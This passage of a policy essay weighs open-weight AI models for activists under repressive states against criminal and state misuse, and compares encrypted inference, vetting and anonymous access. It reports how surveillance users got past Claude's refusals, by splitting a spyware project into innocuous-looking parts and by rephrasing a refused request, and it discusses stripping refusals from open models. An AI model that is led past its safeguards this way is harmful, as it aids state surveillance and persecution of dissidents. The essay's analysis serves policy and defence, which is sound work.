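| Blocking known addresses | Stops people without a VPN | Closes the main sites, but copies appear elsewhere | No effect |
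| Detecting hidden connections | Can expose or break the VPN | Can interrupt a long transfer | No traffic to detect |
| Removing apps | Removes the easiest way in | Removes programs that make models easy to run | Little effect on installed programs |
| Pressing companies | Strong, since the company can bar users or hand over records | Moderate, since a website can delete files | No effect |
| Offering a domestic model | Reduces demand | Reduces demand | Reduces demand |
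| Punishing users | Possible with account or payment records | Possible with records of the download | Requires searching the device or an informant |
| Cutting the network | Stops it unless the state approves the chatbot | Stops it | The model keeps working, without new information |

American companies already bar citizens of some restrictive states from using their hosted chatbots, so these states often need only block the workarounds. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the bans have led to at least 10,800 relay servers that hide users' locations. The state then has to block each relay's address as well.

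A whitelist gives the state finer control. If ChatGPT stayed reachable for some Iranians during a blackout, as the forum post described earlier suggests, the authorities must have tolerated it. They might have done so because businesses and students find a chatbot useful and because it can't, by itself, carry messages between protesters. A state with a tiered internet might also reasonably reserve the best foreign models for approved companies.

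Model downloads are harder to stop for good, because one copy can supply many people. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but developers there still get models from mirrors and Chinese sites. Blocking does the most harm to people who don't know anyone with technical skills. Slowing the connection may work better than blocking a site. The compressed 12-billion-parameter model that fits on an ordinary laptop is a 6.6-gigabyte file, which would take about 15 hours to download at one megabit a second, while a chatbot's answer of a few kilobytes would arrive almost at once. On the degraded internet that Iran restored in May, a person might barely be able to use a hosted chatbot through a VPN but have no realistic chance of downloading a model.

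But people can pass a file from hand to hand, as Iran's volunteers already do with circumvention tools. If volunteers saved a few good models on memory sticks before a crisis, they would get around every measure in the table except searches and punishment.

Restrictive states search people's devices. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, reported in January 2026 that Jordan's security services had used Cellebrite equipment to extract data from activists' devices. A model file of several gigabytes is easy to recognise in such a search, and saved conversations would be far more damaging. The threat is greatest for activists the police already know, because searches take time and officers. A person who has never attracted attention is much safer with a local model than with a chatbot account that leaves records on a server.

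A government could punish people just for having a model, as Xinjiang's authorities have punished people for having WhatsApp. But open-weight models are ordinary tools for programmers, businesses and universities, and Chinese companies publish many of the best, so a general ban would hurt an industry that the state wants to grow. A more plausible law would ban foreign or unfiltered models, or require people to register powerful ones. An activist might then be safer with a popular Chinese model that still refuses some requests. It would help her less, but thousands of other people would have an innocent reason to own the same file.

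### Governments as customers

The activist's opponents have the same tools and usually more money. The most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes surveillance operations that Anthropic found on Claude between January and July. Most of them were connected to China or Iran, and the users included police units, contractors and companies that sell spying services.

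Surveillance has always needed people to read what it collects, and much of what these users wanted from Claude was the work of translators, analysts and programmers. One Chinese office that gathered intelligence on religious groups had apparently replaced several teams of analysts and was producing thousands of investigations a month. Another Chinese user, who knew no Arabic, tried to recruit informants against Uyghurs in Syria by having Claude write messages in Syrian dialect and translate the replies. An Iranian unit sorted 155,216 tweets to pick out 39 opposition accounts.

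Anthropic found that the targets were mostly the communities these governments had always persecuted. AI lets the governments monitor less prominent people in those communities. A security service could always find the staff to follow a famous exile, and with AI it can also keep a file on the people who attend her talks. The targets in the religious case ranged from cardinals to private citizens. A Chinese state security bureau asked for the route of a democracy march in Vancouver and the venues for screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, which the Human Rights Foundation runs.

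Claude's refusals helped less than one might hope.

| User | What Claude did | What Claude refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese police and security units | Wrote daily briefings, and guidance that named ten private citizens for "control" | A weekly report on unrest, until the user rephrased the request |
| Operation against Uyghurs in Syria | Profiled people, wrote messages and translated replies | Covert interrogation and fake personas on a large scale |
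| Two linked Iranian units | Built tools to identify and track people online | Openly worded profiling and propaganda |
| Iranian malware developer | Built parts of spyware and fake download pages | Nine of ten openly malicious requests |

The malware developer avoided refusals by splitting the project into pieces that each looked like ordinary web design. Some of the fake pages were made to look like circumvention tools, so an Iranian looking for a way past the censors could have installed the state's spyware instead. The fraud ring got its letters translated without refusal for much the same reason.

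Monitoring worked better than refusals because Anthropic could look across sessions and accounts. Users gave themselves away by naming their institutions, pasting in official templates or sharing a VPN connection. Anthropic banned every account it linked to these operations. But a banned user can open another account, and Iranian users were already getting in with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, which an Iranian dissident would also need.

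In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring protests in the West. The users said the tool was for Chinese security services, and it seemed to run on a version of Meta's open-weight Llama. The user who wanted help against Japan's prime minister also described a much larger Chinese effort, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. In one case, its members posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident in the United States.

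### What the companies can't see

Three Citizen Lab researchers, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), responded to Anthropic's findings in October in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, an article for Just Security. They welcomed the detail because earlier warnings had rested mostly on what AI might do. They also pointed out that the evidence comes from one company over a few months and that some of the attributions are weak. For instance, Anthropic had only low confidence that the user targeting Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. Its findings also did not show that the surveillance had led to a physical attack.

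Pundyk and colleagues want AI companies to treat cross-border repression as a separate threat, warn the communities at risk and preserve evidence. Google and Apple already warn users targeted by state-backed hackers. Warning victims is harder for an AI company because the victim of a dossier that Claude wrote may never have used Claude, so the researchers suggest warning whole communities in their own languages. None of the main American AI companies had publicly responded by 8 November, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026).

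They also suggest that companies look for suspicious combinations of tasks instead of particular words. Someone who monitors people's social media, works out where they are, infers their politics and lists their weaknesses is probably conducting surveillance. This would catch many of the users who split up their requests. It might also catch some human rights investigators, who work out where a video was filmed and identify the officers in it. To tell the two groups apart, a company would need to look at who the targets are, and so read even more of its users' conversations.

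Records that Anthropic can read create a conflict for activists. They might expose a dissident, but they also let the company discover that a security bureau was asking about a march. If Anthropic couldn't read any records, both the dissident and the bureau would have more privacy.

As with crime, nobody knows how much state surveillance runs on models that no outside company can monitor. Tech Policy Press's *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* adds that victims often take serious risks by reporting it.

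### Would keeping weights closed deny states anything?

In Mali, a single consultant, probably working with the national intelligence service, used Claude to design a system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It could recognise people by their voices, infer secret meetings and flag anyone who used encryption or a VPN. It could also compile a file on any phone number without a court order.

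Claude designed the software, but the finished system ran on the customer's own computers with local models. Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the design work but didn't affect the system already in use. Anthropic didn't name the local models, but they were very likely open-weight models from abroad, since Mali has no well-known AI developer.

If developers had never published such models, this service would have had to send its intercepted calls to a foreign company or pay people to review them. Open weights gave it the same independence and privacy they give a dissident. A security service can also afford better computers than she can, so it can run larger models and get more from each release.

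But keeping future models closed wouldn't disable this system, because summarising call records doesn't require the newest model and the older ones are already on the disk. The consultant apparently couldn't do the engineering locally. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by about half a year, so the next consultant may be able to do that part offline too, where no company would notice. This is the strongest reason to count repression among the harms of releasing more capable models.

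The argument is much weaker for China, which has its own leading developers. An American company that kept its weights closed would deny Chinese security services almost nothing. Even HRF, which campaigns for open models, reports that China, Vietnam and Thailand already run surveillance on AI infrastructure they control.

Surprisingly, many Chinese officials and contractors used Claude. They may have found it better than the domestic models, or just easier for coding. Some may have chosen it themselves without asking their superiors. Whatever their reasons, they accepted the inconvenience of getting round Anthropic's ban and the risk that Americans would read their work. Stricter checks on who can use the best hosted models might therefore hinder these services more than closing the weights of weaker ones. We can't be sure, because Anthropic's records wouldn't include any office that was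 content with a Chinese model on its own servers.

States in between, such as Iran, could lose something, because they have fewer good models of their own and sanctions make it harder to buy the hardware to train them. But as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their models, an American refusal to publish models would delay Iran's access by months at most. Only a restriction that included China's developers would make a lasting difference, and it would also leave a dissident in Tehran without new models, while her government could still ask Beijing for a private copy.

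## Can activists get private AI access without giving everyone an unfiltered model?

Restricting open weights would harm dissidents less if they could get private AI some other way. But Alex Gladstein claims that open weights are the only way to use AI without leaking information. In the Journal of Democracy, he extends the claim from dissidents to journalists and to democracy advocates who plan election monitoring.

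He may mean that activists must run models on their own machines, but his organisation also recommends other tools. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* (2025) lists three options, from least to most private: proxies, which pass questions to a chatbot without revealing who asked; encrypted AI services; and local use. He may instead mean that the model must have published weights, wherever it runs. That is nearly true of what activists can buy today, but companies have begun to offer private use of closed models too.

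### How an encrypted AI service works

A server normally has to decrypt a question before a model can answer it, so whoever controls the server can read it. An encrypted AI service runs the model on protected hardware, which seals off part of a computer's memory so that even the computer's owner can't look inside. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, and Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe roughly the same process:

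1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the sealed memory, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs a certificate containing the fingerprint with a secret key from the chip's manufacturer.
2. The user's app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the service's published source code. If they don't match, the app sends nothing.
3. The app and the sealed program agree on a temporary key, and the app encrypts the question with it.
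4. The operator's ordinary servers pass the encrypted question along. The sealed program decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

With large models, this adds a negligible delay. It also gives users a check that VPN customers lack when a company says it keeps no records. If an encrypted AI service adds code that saves questions, the fingerprint changes and the app won't connect. This only helps if someone competent has read the published code.

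Maple AI runs large open-weight models, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, that wouldn't fit on an activist's laptop. It has a free plan, but *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models* (Lee, 2026) recommends a $20-a-month plan that includes an agent. Users can open an account without an email address and pay in Bitcoin. HRF reports that technically skilled users can check that the app they download comes from the public code.

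Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for the user's Apple device. Apple publishes its server software for inspection, and the device decides whether to accept a particular server, as Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* explains. An outside company relays the requests to hide the user's internet address. But users still have to trust Apple a great deal, because it makes the phone, the server chips and the software.

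Confer comes from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal. It runs open-weight models on protected hardware and encrypts saved conversations with a key from the user's device. Confer therefore stores conversations it cannot read, but police who unlock the device can read them.

### What goes wrong in practice

Protected hardware doesn't help if the operator leaves it switched off or puts faulty software inside it. Miller describes three recent problems:

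- The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in questions to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. The marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which sells only encrypted AI. Phala's breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.
- In early November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code on NEAR AI's service. NEAR had left a control route without a password, and a second flaw let the attacker reach it from outside.
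- At Venice, the key that encrypts the answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the message. An insider could have substituted another key and read the answers.

An outside company, teemoon, had come close to preventing the attack on NEAR when it flagged the missing password in August, but it missed the two flaws that made the missing password dangerous. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed the problem at Venice. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these three services. Public code is an advantage, but most activists can't read it and shouldn't assume that somebody else has read it carefully.

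The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the secret keys that some Intel and AMD chips use to sign their certificates. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected. The attack requires physical access to a server, so the country the server is in matters a good deal. Unmitigated Risk (2026) supports the technology but warns that more vulnerabilities in it are found every year.

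Users also have to trust the chip maker, which could in principle sign a false certificate under government pressure. An American chip maker is a fairly safe choice for an activist in Iran, but American groups worried about their own government may not consider it safe.

Encryption doesn't hide that someone is using the service, or the size and timing of the messages. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers used these patterns to guess what encrypted chatbot conversations were about. For many of the models they tested, they found 5% to 20% of the conversations about money laundering without a false alarm, in a simulation with 10,000 other conversations for each one. A police force could look for talk of protests in the same way. Operators can make this harder by adding random padding to messages.

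A state can also block an encrypted service as easily as it can block ChatGPT, which leaves the activist dependent on a VPN. Mirror sites may not help for long. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #7* (2026) reports that Russia is spending $29 million on an AI system to block them quickly and, according to analysts, to identify the people who create them. In a blackout, the service doesn't work at all.

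Even so, an activist who can reach a well-run encrypted service is much safer with it than with an ordinary chatbot. A government that demands her conversations should get only encrypted data. To read them, it would have to find a flaw, break into the server or seize her device.

Criminals get the same protection. Maple also offers a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with its safeguards against hacking removed, which Lee recommends for security research. It would help activists examine spyware, but also help the people who write it. Criminals could already download such models, but with Maple they don't need an expensive computer or the skill to set one up.

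Maple doesn't have to offer this version to provide encryption, and it could withdraw the version at any time. An encrypted service can also leave out image generation. Activists seldom need it, and people who make child abuse images would want to use it without leaving records.

### Do the weights have to be open?

Taken literally, Gladstein's claim is false, because Apple launched its service in 2024 with its own closed model. Apple also put a smaller closed model on the phone, where it works offline. But these models power Apple's own features and are a poor substitute for the capable, independent agent that Gladstein wants activists to have.

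OpenAI may eventually offer something closer. In November 2026 it began testing Private Inference, which runs its most powerful models on protected hardware, with a small group of business customers (Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). It hasn't announced a price. The Canadian company Cohere also sells businesses an AI service whose data it says it can't read, and it plans to publish the software so that auditors can check (Kerner (2026), *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*).

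An individual activist can't use these business services yet. She can use Maple, but it depends on developers publishing good model weights. If they stopped, Maple could keep running the old models but would gradually fall behind.

Protected hardware might give activists private access to a strong model without the developer giving everyone a copy, because it can hide both the model and the users' questions. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* discusses both uses. A developer could put a closed model on protected machines run by an independent organisation, which would then be unable to copy the weights or read the questions. The developer would need great confidence in the hardware, since a theft of the weights could not be undone.

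Gladstein comes closest to being right about blackouts. During a blackout, an activist can use only a model already on her device, and almost all the models she can choose, inspect and alter are open-weight.

### Catching abuse without reading the questions

The provider of an encrypted service can't do the kind of monitoring that exposed the Cambodian scammers and the Chinese security bureau. Its models can still refuse requests, but refusals do little to prevent fraud.

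Anthropic at first required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Anthropic says a tamper-proof log records every time a reviewer opens the data. The log protects customers against a curious employee, but a court can still demand the stored data.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an automated system the company is trying, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related conversations. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a suspected problem, and its staff don't see the conversation even after an alert. The exception is images of suspected child abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because American law requires it to report them.

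In September 2026, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement for businesses. Customers can keep the records used to detect misuse in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网, in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), adds that alerts go directly to the customer. This suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee but would be useless if the customer were a fraud ring, so a service for the public would have to send alerts to the operator, as OpenAI's system does.

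The same idea might work for individuals. Suppose an automated check wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000, and the service closes an account after three flags. Someone who has 100 innocent conversations has about a 10% chance of being flagged at least once, but only about a 1 in 6,600 chance of losing the account. If the check flags a tenth of a fraudster's conversations, the fraudster has a 99.8% chance of losing the account within 100 conversations. So a fairly crude check could catch persistent criminals and spare most other people, without anyone reading their conversations.

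But this calculation assumes that false alarms are random, and the activist's won't be. If she spends a month examining spyware, the check may flag a tenth of her conversations too. She would then have to show the operator her conversations or lose her account. OpenAI gives businesses this choice when they appeal, but it is much harder for someone hiding from a government. The system also has to connect conversations to an account, which gives governments a reason to demand the alerts themselves, though an anonymous account would reduce that danger.

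If the check runs on the user's own device, a criminal can alter the app to remove it, unless the device accepts only approved software. A government could also order the company to use the check to look for political material. Critics raised this objection when Apple proposed in 2021 to check iPhone photographs for known child abuse images, and Apple dropped the plan the following year.

Users can't remove the check when it runs inside the protected hardware, and the published code can limit what information it sends out. If an alert can contain only one of eight categories and one of four severity levels, there are 32 possible alerts, far too few to reveal a conversation. But a single category would be enough to mark someone as a political organiser, so outsiders need to see the list. They also need to test how the system assigns the categories, although criminals could use the same tests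 to practise evading the check.

Checks inside the hardware are therefore the more promising approach. They would probably work better against repeated fraud than against a single dangerous question. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much abuse they catch.

### Publishing weights with the danger left out

A developer could instead publish the weights but make them less useful to criminals. No one can block or observe a downloaded model, and it works during an internet blackout. Activists could leave the model's refusals in place for most of their tasks.

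Criminals, however, won't keep a model's refusals in place. Özcan and colleagues note that hundreds of versions without refusals appeared after OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025. In the tests described earlier, models altered in this way complied with most harmful requests.

Some researchers have tried to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge. Özcan and colleagues report complaints that these methods damage useful abilities or are too easy to reverse, but think it is too early to give up on them.

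Leaving the material out of training works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from the text they used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of that material. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. Filtering didn't harm their unrelated abilities.

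Three hundred million tokens is roughly the length of 2,000 to 3,000 books, so a casual user is unlikely to collect and prepare that much specialist material, though a well-funded group might. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The experiment also used small models, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing information from ordinary biology.

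Filtering out this material reduces the risk of the worst harm without removing much that activists would use, but it doesn't eliminate that risk or do anything about fraud.

### Vetting without keeping a list

Perhaps companies could offer activists special access through human rights groups. A trusted group would vouch for an activist, and the company would then give her a hosted model that answers questions about spyware or doesn't store her conversations. Criminals would gain little unless they bought or stole her account, and the company could close it. Governments could still block the service, though, and it wouldn't work during an internet blackout.

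Özcan and colleagues suggest that some developers might give the weights themselves only to verified users. That is much riskier, because a single careless or dishonest recipient can leak them. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had put the weights online for everyone.

The greater danger for activists is that someone could obtain the list of people approved for access. After the killings of protesters in January 2026, HRF reports, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards tried to identify people documenting the crackdown by sending out malware disguised as lists of the dead. A list of dissidents who use AI would be far more useful to them. Activists can't rely on friendly governments to protect such a list either. In 2022, a British official accidentally sent out a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000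 Afghans who had asked to move to Britain after the Taliban took power.

Companies can avoid holding names by using blind signatures, a cryptographic method from the 1980s. It works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The activist writes a random number on a slip of paper and seals it inside. A human rights group that knows her signs the envelope, and the carbon copies the signature onto the slip. She later takes out the slip and gives it to the AI company, which can see that the group approved someone but not whom. The group can't connect the number to her either, because it never saw it.

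The group still knows whom it approved, but it often knew these people already. If someone abuses the access, the company can cancel that token or give the group fewer tokens, but it can't find out which member was responsible. Governments also set up fake charities, so somebody has to vet the groups.

Even a perfect vouching system would mainly help activists with connections, such as those the Human Rights Foundation trains. An organiser in a provincial town may need the protection just as much but have nobody to vouch for her.

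### Hiding the person but not the question

Activists can get anonymous access without anyone's approval. PayPerQ and Routstr, two of the proxies HRF recommends, accept Bitcoin and mix many people's questions together before passing them to a hosted model. An activist who connects through a VPN or Tor can use some of the best closed models without giving the companies that run them her name, card number or location.

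With anonymous access, the company still reads the activist's question, which may be enough to identify her. Few people would send "Plan a march for the nurses' union in Shiraz on Friday." A proxy also adds another business that could leak, and Moore used fake secrets to show that some providers do. Anonymous access works well for translating a report that the activist will publish anyway, but poorly for planning a secret meeting. A service that combines anonymous access with encryption, as Maple can, hides both the person and the question.

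Paying anonymously is difficult because Bitcoin payments are public and many exchanges ask for identification. Lee therefore adds the condition that users obtain anonymous Bitcoin and make no mistakes. A charity could instead buy prepaid codes and give them to activists. At Maple's price of $20 a month, access for 1,000 activists would cost $240,000 a year.

Anonymous access appeals to criminals mainly because it lets them return easily after a ban. The AI company can still refuse requests and read conversations, so anonymous access preserves more of its defences than encryption does. But if a proxy sends everyone's questions through one account, the company may struggle to tell whether ten suspicious requests came from one person or ten. It may then block the whole proxy, including the activists who use it.

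### How the options compare

Activists can combine these options, for example by keeping a small downloaded model, with its refusals intact, for blackouts and their most sensitive questions, and using an encrypted service for work that needs a stronger model. Neither model has to be unfiltered, except perhaps for examining spyware. The table includes an unfiltered local model for comparison.

| Option | Unblockable? | Unobservable? | Unfiltered? | Works in a blackout? | What criminals gain |
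|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted service without abuse checks | No | Hides questions, but not that she uses it | Depends on the models offered | No | Strong models and no readable records |
| Encrypted service with checks inside the hardware | No | Mostly, but the operator gets alerts | No | No | Privacy until the alerts add up |
| Local model with its refusals | Yes, once downloaded | Yes, unless police search the device | No, until someone removes the refusals | Yes | Nearly as much as from an unfiltered model |
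| Local model trained without the most dangerous material | Yes, once downloaded | Yes, unless police search the device | Refusals come off, but the knowledge is missing | Yes | Help with fraud, but less with biological weapons |
| Vetted access to a hosted model | No | Only if also encrypted | For approved tasks | No | Little, unless they buy or steal access |
| Anonymous access to a hosted model | Only while a circumvention tool works | Hides the person, but not the question | No | No | An easy return after a ban |
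| Unfiltered local model | Yes, once downloaded | Yes, unless police search the device | Yes | Yes | Everything the model can do |

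## How should developers and governments decide?

Some activists would lose a great deal if developers stopped publishing model weights. Others could switch to an encrypted service and hardly notice. Criminals differ in the same way, so the number of activists and criminals who use a model matters less than how many of each have no good substitute for it. Over one year, the value of a release is roughly:

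Net value = (activists without a substitute × their average gain) − (criminals without a substitute × the average harm they add) − (chance of a very large harm × its size)

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so the formula can't settle the matter. It can show which of them are worth arguing about.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people download a new language model. Of these, 1,000 are activists, and half of them have no good substitute. Another 5,000 are criminals, but only a tenth of them lack a substitute, because the rest could do the same work with a hosted model or an older download. Suppose also that each year, the model gives each activist without a substitute a benefit as large as the harm of one ordinary crime, such as a fraud, and lets each criminal without one do that much additional harm. The benefit to 500 activists then equals the harm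 from 500 criminals, even though the model has five times as many criminal users as activists.

Now suppose the release also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster as bad as 10 million ordinary crimes. On average, that risk adds as much harm as 1,000 ordinary crimes a year, twice the harm the criminals do. The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same.

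| Change | Activists' gain | Criminals' harm | Average cost of disaster | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| No activist has a substitute | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | −500 |
| Only a tenth of activists lack a substitute | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | −1,400 |
| Each activist gains ten times as much | 5,000 | 500 | 1,000 | +3,500 |
| Half of the criminals lack a substitute | 500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | −3,000 |
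| Each criminal adds a tenth as much harm | 500 | 50 | 1,000 | −550 |
| The chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 500 | 100 | −100 |
| The chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 10,000 | −10,000 |

The share of activists without a substitute can at most double, which wouldn't be enough by itself to make this release worthwhile. Preventing all the ordinary crime wouldn't be enough either. The result depends mostly on the chance of disaster and on how much each activist gains, because reasonable estimates of either could be ten or a hundred times higher or lower.

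### How much does an activist gain?

In the example, the release breaks even if each activist without a substitute gains three units instead of one. The FBI's figures for AI-related crime in 2025 work out at about $40,000 lost per complaint. Suppose that each year private access saves 25 of the 500 activists from five-year prison sentences, a total of 125 years in prison. For the release to break even, each year in prison would have to be as bad as 12 frauds, or a loss of about $480,000. Many people would say a year in an Iranian prison is worse than that.

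But if private access saves only one activist in 200, each year in prison would have to be as bad as losing $4.8 million, and far fewer people would agree that it is. So we need to know how many arrests private AI prevents, but nobody has even a rough estimate. Activists also benefit from the work private AI helps them do, which is just as hard to measure.

### How should the chance of disaster count?

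When this number is uncertain, the higher estimates have the most effect on the average. If 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely, the average is about 1 in 2,000, not 1 in 10,000, which only seems to be in the middle. In the example, that average means 5,050 expected crimes a year, almost all of which come from the more pessimistic figure.

The example also understates the size of the worst disasters. A pandemic that killed 30 million people would be far worse than 10 million frauds. If a model noticeably raises the chance of one, no plausible benefit to activists will make up for it. It therefore makes sense to test a model for this kind of danger first, and to weigh its benefit to activists against ordinary crime only if it passes.

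Activists could object that the formula includes a rare, very large harm but no rare, very large benefit, such as the chance that AI helps people bring down a dictatorship. If a release added a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of freeing a country, and that was worth as much as preventing 10 million ordinary crimes, it would exactly cancel the disaster in the example. The evidence for such an effect is thin. The students in Beijing who got uncensored news didn't protest more, although Russians in cities with more users of an open social network did. Researchers can test whether a model helps people with laboratory work, but they have no test for whether it would help bring down a dictatorship. Still, anyone who counts speculative harms should also consider this kind of benefit.

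### What the formula leaves out

Most of the other 94,000 people who downloaded the model have substitutes, but the model may save them money or let them adapt it to their work. If each gained a hundredth of a unit, that would add 940 units and bring the total almost to zero. Ordinary business use could therefore affect the total more than activists' use does.

Security services belong on the other side. One surveillance system like the consultant's in Mali might outweigh the gains of a great many activists.

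The result also depends on the kind of model. Suppose an image generator has the same 1,000 activists among its users, but only ten lack a substitute. Another 100 people use it to make child abuse images, 90 of whom would not risk using a hosted service, and each does as much harm as 100 frauds. Releasing the model then gives the activists 10 units of benefit and adds 9,000 units of harm. The gap is large enough that the release is a bad idea even if these numbers are imprecise. A developer could well reach a different answer for a language model, so a single policy on "open weights" is too crude.

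### Rights to information and privacy

People who believe in rights may refuse to weigh benefits against harms in this way. A court doesn't ask whether an article does more good than harm before it lets a newspaper publish it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects privacy and the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information". If an activist has these rights, a government can't take them away just because other people would be slightly better off.

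A right to receive information doesn't oblige anyone to produce it, so a company doesn't violate an activist's rights by keeping its model closed, any more than a publisher does by turning down a book. The rights argument is much stronger against a government that forbids a willing developer to publish. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from a US Commerce Department agency, notes that some commenters thought the US Constitution would protect the publication of weights, as some courts have found that it protects open-source software.

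Victims have rights too, and international law lets governments restrict expression to protect other people. The restriction has to be necessary and proportionate, so a government should first look for a milder measure that would work. A ban on all capable open-weight models would probably fail this test, because developers could reduce the biological risk by leaving dangerous virology out of the training data. A ban on one model that had given novices substantial help in a laboratory trial might pass. This test is better than only adding up the benefits and harms when a ban would spare many people small losses but lead to a few activists being imprisoned.

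Enforcing a ban on open weights would also cause problems. NTIA points out that a country with such a ban would have to restrict websites to keep its citizens from reaching models published elsewhere. A democracy would then be blocking model downloads much as China does, and some of its citizens would need VPNs to download them.

### Does a developer answer for what others do?

Many developers would say that the crimes are the criminals' fault, and this argument has some merit. A shopkeeper who sells a thousand kitchen knives knows that somebody may misuse one. We don't blame the shopkeeper for that, though we would blame one who sold a knife to a customer shouting threats. A developer who publishes weights is more like the first shopkeeper, because the developer knows that some users will be criminals but doesn't know which.

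The comparison is weaker when the likely harm is enormous, or when the product performs much of the harmful task itself. A developer whose own tests show that a model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon can't reasonably claim to be surprised by that use. Responsibility should therefore depend on what the developer could have learned before release, how bad the harm could be and whether an easy precaution would have prevented it. A licence that forbids misuse is a weak precaution. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

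Developers should also count the consequences of other people's choices either on both sides or on neither. If a developer deserves no blame for fraud because other people chose to commit it, then it also deserves little credit for what activists achieve. By the same reasoning, a developer that keeps its model closed isn't to blame if a government then arrests an activist.

Legal liability makes this harder, because developers would pay for the harm but receive nothing for most of the benefit. In the worked example, if courts made the developer compensate the victims of all 500 crimes, it would have a reason to withhold the model even if the activists, who downloaded it for free, gained three times as much as the victims lost. With no liability, the developer might release the model even if the victims lost three times as much as the activists gained, if publishing was good for business.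 A compromise would be to hold developers liable for skipping reasonable tests and precautions, but not for every crime that follows.

American lawmakers are moving towards more liability for AI developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan had proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue companies that develop AI. The details will matter for open-weight models. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) observes that safety proposals often assume that one company develops a product, distributes it and controls what happens afterwards. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot obey a law that requires it to cut off dangerous users. In California, open-source developers pointed out such problems and persuaded lawmakers to change their bills without giving up the safety goals.

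People who remove a model's refusals and republish it, and those who run the websites that host the result, are also responsible because each has made a separate choice. Acting against the few accounts that copy unfiltered models in bulk could slow the spread of these models without restricting the original developer.

### Who should bear the cost?

Suspicious use of Tor is most common in free countries, while activists under repressive governments get much of the benefit. Uncensorable AI may follow the same pattern. A pensioner in Ohio who loses her savings to a scammer could fairly ask why she should bear that loss so that an Iranian can organise freely. Her government has special duties to her, and she never agreed to the arrangement.

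Governments impose costs on their citizens to help foreigners when they give aid, admit refugees or impose sanctions. But voters can see these policies and reject them, and taxes spread the cost. When a model is published, the losses fall on whoever happens to become a victim. I think this difference is a better objection to publishing than the claim that foreigners don't count, and governments could partly answer it by compensating victims. Compensation for the 500 frauds in the example, at $40,000 each, would cost $20 million, or about 20 cents for each of 100 million taxpayers.

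People who care more about their fellow citizens can also include that preference in the calculation. If we ignore the disaster for now and suppose that each activist gains three units, the release would be worthwhile for anyone who gives a foreigner's interests more than a third of the weight of a fellow citizen's.

Neither reply works for the worst harms. Money can't compensate an abused child or someone killed in a pandemic. A pandemic would also spread to countries like Iran, so activists there have as much reason as anyone to want developers to prevent one.

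### What the main camps want

In 2024, NTIA studied open-weight models for President Biden and concluded that there wasn't enough evidence either to restrict them or to promise never to do so. It advised the government to collect evidence, decide in advance which findings would be alarming, and act if they appeared. That evidence would include how far open models lag behind the best closed ones.

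The most useful part of its method was a strict definition of marginal risks and benefits. An effect counted only if it met three conditions:

- it was larger for open-weight models than for closed ones;
- it was larger than for other technologies, such as search engines, or for less powerful AI models;
- it came from future models, over and above those already public.

This test is demanding when applied to activists. The privacy of running a model on a laptop meets the first two conditions, but a new model meets the third only if it does something for activists that their existing models can't.

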